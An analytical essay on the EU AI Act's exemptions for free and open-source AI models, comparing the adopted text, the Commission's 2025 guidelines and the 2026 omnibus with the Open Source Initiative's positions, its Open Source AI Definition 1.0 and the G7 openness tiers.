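Article 55 adds to the duties in Articles 53 and 54, according to Springlex's *Article 55 Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. According to Open Future's summary of the December draft, these additional duties included evaluating the model, testing it against attack, reducing systemic risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping the model secure.

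The open licence therefore exempts the lab from three duties for the smaller model and from none for the larger one. The lab could lose these exemptions without changing the licence. Selling technical support for the smaller model would count against the exemption under recital 103. The Commission can also designate the smaller model as posing systemic risk, even though it is below the threshold, using criteria such as the number of registered users and the size of the dataset.

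### The OSI's positions beside the adopted text

The adopted text comes closest to the OSI's views in its description of the licence. Article 53(2) requires a licence that allows access, usage, modification and distribution, which nearly match the OSI's four freedoms, and recital 102 also mentions studying. The text lacks the OSI's phrase "for any purpose", which leaves unclear whether a licence that permits every use of a model except medical ones allows "usage". One can argue that it does not, because recital 102 lists only two conditions that a licence may impose, credit and comparable terms, and a ban on medical use is neither. But the article does not explicitly exclude such a licence, and the Commission did not give its own interpretation until 2025.

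The adopted AI Act does not fully meet any of the OSI's 2023 positions. The last two positions in the table were requests about the Cyber Resilience Act, so for those the comparison shows only whether the AI Act follows the same principle.

| OSI position | Adopted text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Act creates unintended risk for open-source software | Articles 2(12) and 25(4) exempt many systems and components, but not high-risk systems | Partly met |
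| The tools needed to enforce the Act may not be ready in time | The 2024 text kept August 2026 as the general starting date; the 2026 amendment delayed the high-risk rules, partly because standards were late | Partly met, in 2026 |
| "Open source AI" is unclear, and the community should define it | Article 53(2) and recital 102 set conditions, but leave key terms undefined and give the community no role | Partly met |
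| A licence may not restrict users or fields of use | The licence must allow "usage", though not expressly for any purpose | Partly met |
| A duty should fall only on the party whose action triggers it, such as a commercial deployer | Article 25 does this for most components, but makers of general-purpose models have duties even if they release them for free | Partly met |
| The Commission should consult open-source communities as a "fourth sector" | The open-source provisions do not require any consultation | Not met |
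| The law should exclude all activity before commercial deployment | Article 2(8) excludes research and development before release, but a free release can count as placing on the market | Partly met |
| The law should not exclude open-source software as such, because of openwashing | Article 2(12) depends on the licence; Article 53(2) also requires publication of the parameters and other information | Partly met, for models |

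Where the adopted law matches the OSI's positions, the OSI did not necessarily cause the match. The phrase "run, copy, distribute, study, change and improve" in recital 102 was already in Parliament's draft of March 2023, before Maffulli complained about the exception. Other organisations had also asked for the main change made in the trilogue. Open Future's coalition did so in its April letter, and in September, according to Kazeeva, Meta proposed deleting the exclusion of foundation models. Meta also wanted the exemption to cover "similarly permissive licences", but did not get this. That outcome fits the OSI's view that open source means more than a generous licence, but there is no evidence that the OSI argued the point with the negotiators.

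### Does the exemption reward partial openness?

Keller noted that practitioners were still discussing what open-source AI meant, but credited the compromise with "some definitional clarity" because it required a provider to publish more than a licence normally does. This is partly true of the adopted text, which specifies what kinds of things a provider must publish, but not how much. The Act does not define "information on the model architecture", and as Kazeeva observes, it is unclear whether this includes source code. It is also unclear whether a two-page description would be enough.

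She also finds a contradiction in recital 102, which can be read as requiring either that the provider publishes the parameters and information or that the licence grants the listed freedoms. This seems less serious, because Article 53(2) joins the two requirements with "and", and a recital cannot relax the requirements of the article it explains.

Keller's main complaint was that an open model could end up less well documented than a closed one. He expected this to create "a strong incentive" for companies to adopt open licences while ignoring their spirit. The Act's text supports his point about documentation, since it exempts open models from documentation that makers of closed models must have ready for the authorities. According to Kazeeva's summary of the annexes, this includes the design of the training process, how the provider obtained and selected the data, how it checked for bias,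 and how much computing power and energy it used.

A good argument for the exemption is that anyone can download an open model and test what it can do, whereas the documentation under (a) and (b) goes to regulators and to companies that build on the model. Researchers therefore don't have to trust the maker's account of the model's weaknesses. The model's size, licence, and input and output formats will usually be public anyway. Recital 102 reflects this view, treating models that meet the publication conditions as ensuring "high levels of transparency and openness".

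But testing a model does not show where its training data came from or what its maker did about bias. The public summary gives only some of this information, because under recital 107 it should describe the main data collections broadly rather than in technical detail. A company building a hiring tool on an open model could therefore know less about bias in the training data than a competitor that licensed a closed one.

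The incentive is weaker than Keller feared. To qualify for the exemption, a company has to give away its weights and let others modify and distribute them, and in return it only avoids paperwork that Keller considered relatively easy for a well-run open project. A company seems unlikely to open a valuable model for that reason. The exemption is more likely to appeal to a company that has already decided to publish its weights, since it can then qualify without releasing its training code or data.

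Kazeeva's criticism is most convincing here. She argues that the Act will encourage "openish" models, whose makers publish some parts and withhold others, and that users will trust these models too much. She also argues that the exemption has little practical value, because the maker of a model that met the OSI's later definition would have to disclose nearly all the exempt information anyway. The two arguments are compatible because they apply to different models. A fully open project has already published most of what the exemption would let it withhold, while a company that publishes only what Article 53(2) requires saves the work of documenting the rest. The exemption therefore most benefits the makers of the least open models that qualify.

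Keller proposed keeping the exception for open-source systems but removing it for general-purpose models, so that the basic documentation duties would apply to every model. Lawmakers did not take this up in 2024, and the 2026 amendment left the exemptions in Articles 53 and 54 unchanged.

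## The Open Source AI Definition and its use in applying the Act, 2024 to 2026

The OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition on 28 October 2024, almost three months after the AI Act came into force. That was too late to affect the wording of the exemptions. But the Commission still had to interpret them, and the OSI tried to persuade officials and members of Parliament to use its definition of "open source".

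### What version 1.0 requires

The Open Source Initiative calls an AI system open source if anyone may use it for any purpose without asking permission, study it, modify it for any purpose, and share it with or without changes. These freedoms are worth little to someone who has no practical way to change the system, so developers must also release the "preferred form" for modifying it. In software this is the source code. For machine learning it consists of:

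- the parameters, such as the weights, under terms approved by the OSI;
- the complete source code used to train and run the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence;
- "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent" system.

The data information must describe where all the training data came from and how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, including any data that the developer cannot share. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, even for a fee, and say where to get it. The same rules apply to a model or a set of weights released alone, so weights without the training code and data information do not qualify.

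Article 53(2) of the Act requires much less than the OSI's definition. A provider has to publish the model's parameters and information on its architecture and use. A company that trained an image generator on films could meet these conditions without naming any of the films in its release, although it would still have to publish a summary of its training content. Under the OSI's definition, it would have to name every film and publish its training code.

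Wolters Kluwer's legal blog post *Open Source Artificial Intelligence Definition 1.0* finds the OSI's data requirement stricter than the Act's public summary requirement, partly because the OSI makes no exception for trade secrets. But the post expects little friction between the two standards, since the Act governs access to the EU market and the OSI only decides who deserves a label. This seems too relaxed, because the Act uses the same label to decide who is exempt from certain duties, so a looser definition can give a company a legal advantage.

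### How far the Act shaped the definition

The OSI's work on AI began in 2022. In its *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* (2024), Maffulli describes months of conversations with lawyers, AI developers and others, which became a podcast. In those conversations, nobody could say what the "program" was in an AI system, or what corresponded to its source code. Maffulli mentions regulation only as one of the places where people were using the term "open source AI" without an agreed meaning.

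The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) later gave regulation a larger role, saying that regulatory needs, particularly in the EU, "significantly influenced" the definition. Maris had been more cautious at FOSDEM that February. He said the OSI had written the definition "with lawmakers in mind", but not for lawmakers, and that it "just happens to be a very good solution".

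If the Act influenced the definition, it most likely influenced the rule on data. In its 2025 report, the OSI defends that rule largely on legal grounds. EU copyright law allows developers to train on copyrighted works but not to redistribute them, and patients may agree to let a medical AI learn from their records without agreeing to publication. In 2024, however, Maffulli had given a technical reason. He wrote that data helps people understand a system but is not the preferred form for modifying it. Study groups that voted on the options shaped this conclusion. The legal explanation came later, when the OSI was promoting the definition in Brussels and had a motive to stress how well it suited lawmakers.

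The definition's text contains little evidence that the Act influenced it. It cites the Free Software Definition for the freedoms and the OECD for the meaning of "AI system", but not the Act. Both the Act and the definition require "sufficiently detailed" information on training data. The OSI may have borrowed the phrase from the Act, but it is a common one. The Act probably made the OSI's work more urgent and gave it reasons to tolerate unpublished data. It is unlikely to have affected the freedoms, which the OSI carried over from software.

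### The dispute over training data

On the Open Source Initiative's forum, a member who had co-written a paper on the Act's exemption complained that the OSI had "watered down" its definition by requiring "merely data information". He expected companies to comply in whatever way involved the least trouble and legal exposure. He thought the categories for private data and for data obtainable for a fee gave them "a lot of wiggle room for bad-faith compliance", and nobody had established how much detail was enough.

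Maris, who wrote in the same thread that he had been "responsible for creating" the Act's exemption, replied with the questions lawmakers kept asking him. Some data is private, such as the scans used to train a medical model. Copyright also varies by country. At FOSDEM he had cited the King James Bible, which is free to use in most of the EU but under Crown copyright in the United Kingdom.

His third point was legal certainty. If the definition required developers to publish every item of training data, he argued, and someone then found one copyrighted image in a popular dataset, every model trained on that dataset would become proprietary, with "massive consequences" for its developers' duties under the Act. He added that describing data in the required detail is so laborious that publishing it is almost always easier. He knew of no system that met the definition while withholding its dataset.

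These are good reasons for excusing developers who cannot publish their data, but not those who could and would rather not. The OSI's descriptions of its definition are stricter on this point than the definition's text. Maris told FOSDEM that developers must share all the data that they legally and technically can, and the OSI's description titled *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* lists "all legally shareable data" among the expected components. The text of version 1.0 contains no such rule. A company that paid people to write a million questions and answers, and owns them, could apparently keep them secret and publish only a description. So the objection is right about the text, even if Maris was right about practice up to then.

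Free-software groups had no ready alternative. Slides by the OSPO Alliance (2025), which promotes open source within organisations, quote Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, who did not yet know whether public training sets were the only way to respect users' rights. He thought a reasonable answer would take at least a decade. The Free Software Foundation would call an application trained on private medical data nonfree, but thought that using it might be ethically excusable. Maris responded to the idea of waiting by saying that one or two large companies would have defined the term in the meantime.

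### A yes-or-no test

Maris was referring to Meta. He summarised its case at FOSDEM, but he was lobbying against it and may not have presented it fairly. By his account, Meta argued that AI is so different from software that the old understanding of open source no longer applies, that giving AI to everyone without restrictions is dangerous, and that its own Llama models are the most widely used. If the first argument is right, the OSI cannot simply apply its yes-or-no test for software to AI.

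The OSPO Alliance's slides record the complaint that people have made thousands of modified versions of Llama without its training code, and that none of the leading commercial releases meets the Open Source AI Definition. The analyst firm RedMonk wrote in 2026 that adoption of the definition had been "minimal" and that AI would need a spectrum from closed to open, because code is only a small part of AI. Wolters Kluwer's post also supported having several tiers.

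Maffulli compared the definition to a gate. Linux and BSD have very different licences, but both count as open source because both meet the minimum requirements. OpenForum Europe agreed, arguing that people either have the freedoms to use, study, modify and distribute or they don't, though it expected the requirements for data information to evolve.

The disagreement matters less for the AI Act than it seems to. A provider either has to write the technical documentation or does not, so even a regulator who sees openness as a spectrum must choose a cut-off. The critics' idea is still useful, because the cut-off could differ from duty to duty. For instance, the law could excuse a developer only from documenting what it had already published.

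### The Code of Practice

The first dispute over applying the Act concerned the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary set of rules that providers can follow to show that they comply. Early drafts required acceptable-use policies, which list what users may not do with a model, and a prohibition on certain uses. Both conflict with the OSI's ban on field-of-use restrictions. The OSI said developers would have had to choose between following the Code and being open source. It also thought the rules were pointless for models that people run on their own computers, because users could remove the restrictions or ignore the policy.

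The OSI objected in the first round of feedback. After seeing no improvement in the second draft, it wrote to the chairs together with like-minded organisations. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, made acceptable-use policies optional and exempted open-source AI from having to prohibit certain downstream uses.

This account of events comes from the OSI, which later wrote in its *2025 Annual Report* that its intervention had helped to avoid "crippling, unworkable regulatory compliance traps". The drafters did change what the OSI had asked them to change, but they made the policies optional for every provider, whereas Maris would have accepted an exception for open source. Makers of closed models also benefited and may have asked for the same change. The danger was also smaller than the OSI's description suggests, because a provider may prove compliance without the Code, although doing so brings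 more questions from the AI Office.

### The letter about Llama

On 10 April 2025, members of the European Parliament wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, about companies that call restricted models open source. CADE's *EU lawmakers urge strict definition of open source AI* (2025) counted 30 signatories and called them progressive. The copy of the letter on the OSI's website, *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), has 31 names, including two members of the centre-right European People's Party. One of the two, Axel Voss, was the rapporteur for the opinion that contained Parliament's first exemption.

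The members wrote that Meta prohibited the use of Llama to train other AI systems and forced anyone whose Llama-based product became highly successful to negotiate a special licence. They also objected that some large companies withheld code and information about training data, which left smaller firms unable to check the models for bias or for data-protection and copyright problems. They urged the Commission to clarify that such systems are not open source under the Act.

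The OSI helped with the letter. Two months earlier, Maris told FOSDEM that members were preparing it "with our support", and the annual report describes the OSI's contribution as technical expertise. Both of the letter's footnotes link to the OSI's website. It is not known how much of the text the OSI wrote.

Its influence shows in the members' statement that Parliament had exempted systems whose licence allows anyone to use, study, modify and share them "without restrictions on user or use case". That phrase expresses the OSI's rule and has no equivalent in Article 53(2). The members were more cautious about the new definition. They asked the Commission only to monitor "ongoing multilateral efforts" to define open-source AI (with a link to the OSI's page) and to consider issuing guidance.

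### The Commission's guidelines of July 2025

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025. They are not binding, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) notes that the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The OSI had sent the Commission feedback that year on the definition of open-source AI.

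A licence must grant all four of the rights to access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The European Commission (2025) gives these examples of terms that forfeit the exemption:

- limits to non-commercial or research-only use;
- bans on distributing the model or its components;
- restrictions that begin when a product reaches a certain number of users;
- a requirement to obtain a separate commercial licence for specific uses.

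Training data does not have to be open, but the duties on copyright and the public summary still apply. Under the Commission's guidelines, the information a provider publishes about a model's use must cover at least its inputs and outputs, its capabilities and limitations, and the technical means needed to build it into a system. The guidelines do not list training code among the requirements.

They allow more commercial activity than recital 103 appeared to. A developer may sell support or premium versions, as long as these are optional and the model remains free to use. The developer loses the exemption if the model would not work without the paid support, or if the model is offered only on a platform that charges for access or carries paid advertising.

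The Llama licence fails this test. According to Wolters Kluwer's post, the terms for Llama 2 denied reuse to licensees with more than 700 million monthly active users, which is almost exactly the Commission's third example. They also barred people from using the model to improve other large language models. The Commission accepts limits on use only for safety, but this restriction protects Meta from competition and is unrelated to safety. A comment under the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* quotes a Llama 4 term under which the multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) are not licensed to people living in the EU or companies based there. The Commission understands access as a right of "anyone interested", and gives country of origin as an example of unfair discrimination in safety checks.

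Meta can still offer Llama in the EU. It just cannot use the exemption, and so owes the same documentation as the maker of a closed model. On this point the Commission and the OSI agree. They part over releases with better licences:

| Release | Exempt under the guidelines? | Open source under the OSI's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights under the Llama 2 licence | No | No |
| Weights under a permissive licence, with the required information but no training code or data information | Yes | No |
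| The same, with complete code and data information | Yes | Yes |
| A complete release whose licence bans a few dangerous uses | Possibly | No |
| A complete release offered only on the maker's own site, with paid advertising | No | Yes |
| A complete release of a model with systemic risk | No | Yes |

A release that bans a few uses is the hardest to judge. The Commission's guidelines allow no restrictions on use except those that ensure credit and comparable terms of distribution, but four paragraphs later they accept "specific, safety-oriented terms" against uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, if the terms are proportionate and don't unfairly target particular users. A ban on helping to build weapons would probably pass. A ban on all medical uses, like the one participants in the OSI's first meeting attributed to Stable Diffusion, would be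 hard to defend as proportionate, but the guidelines don't rule it out. The OSI had just worked to keep compulsory restrictions like these out of the Code of Practice, and the Commission now let developers adopt them voluntarily and still count as open source.

The members of Parliament therefore got most of what they wanted on licences but little on withheld code and data, because a company that uses a permissive licence can still withhold both.

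### Enforcement and the omnibus in 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, test the models, order a recall, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The OSI's statement that month, *EU AI Act and CRA*, notes that enforcement has begun but mentions no case about an open-source licence. A ruling on the Llama models in the April letter may not come soon. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

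The 2026 amendment, known as the digital omnibus, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It did not change the conditions for open general-purpose models, but it reworded Article 25(4), which covers written agreements between the builders of high-risk systems and their suppliers. The list of what suppliers may provide now includes an "AI model" alongside tools, services, components and processes (European Parliament and Council, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The open-source exception still covers only "tools, services, processes, or components, other than general-purpose AI models".

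The better reading is that a narrow open-source model, such as one that reads X-rays, is still a "component" and keeps the exception, although someone could now argue otherwise. Lawmakers would not have needed to exclude general-purpose models from the components if no model were a component.

Under recital 41 of the omnibus, the Commission also loses its power to approve a code of practice by implementing act. Such approval could have given the Code general validity across the EU. In hindsight, this makes the OSI's fight over use policies look less important, since any rule on them would have stayed voluntary. According to the timeline the OSI published in August, additional prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026.

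### The OSI's statements and plans in 2026

The OSI no longer treated the exemption as its main concern. In its August statement, it said that the Commission had invited it to support work on codes of practice under the Act, and it promised to keep working with policymakers. It did not ask for any change to the exemptions or the guidelines. In May, Maris (2026) had questioned only whether open-source models could feasibly mark their output as artificial, in *ORC response to EC Consultation on draft AI Act transparency guidelines*. He thought it was enough that the requirement applies only when a model is placed on the market. That may be optimistic for general-purpose models, because the Commission's guidelines give uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

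Duane O'Brien, who had succeeded Maffulli as executive director, was more worried about US policy. In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever* (O'Brien, 2026), he opposed possible US restrictions on "Open Weights and Open Source AI", defending both kinds of release but naming them separately.

That distinction comes from the OSI's most prominent work of the year. On 29 May, the digital ministers of the G7, a group of large industrial democracies, approved a non-binding vocabulary for open AI. The Open Source Initiative (2026) says that its staff helped to draft the document and took part in the negotiations. The G7 (2026) describes openness as a spectrum that is "not binary", and divides it into four tiers:

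- "Open Source AI with Open Data" includes the weights, the code and all the training data;
- "Open Source AI" allows gaps in the data where sharing is legally or technically impossible, and requires data information about whatever is missing;
- "Open Weights AI" needs only the weights and the code to run the model, under an open-source licence;
- "Weights Available AI" has a licence that restricts use.

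The second tier closes the loophole in version 1.0, because a company that merely prefers to keep its data secret no longer qualifies. The OSI acknowledged that the G7's exception is narrower than the one in its own definition. The tiers also show how much the Act's usage differs from the OSI's. A model can qualify for the exemption in Article 53(2) as "free and open-source" while the G7 would call it only "Open Weights". The G7 would call Llama "Weights Available" because of its restrictions.

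Slides from the OSI's *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025) call version 1.0 of the definition a "conversation starter" and set out a process to fix its major issues by the last quarter of 2026. At the end of August 2026, the OSI's FAQ was still headed "1.0". That month, *Europe and Open Source AI* (2026), a report from the AI and Society Institute, called the meaning of open-source AI "unsettled" but urged the EU to adopt the OSI's definition as a minimum condition for public funding.
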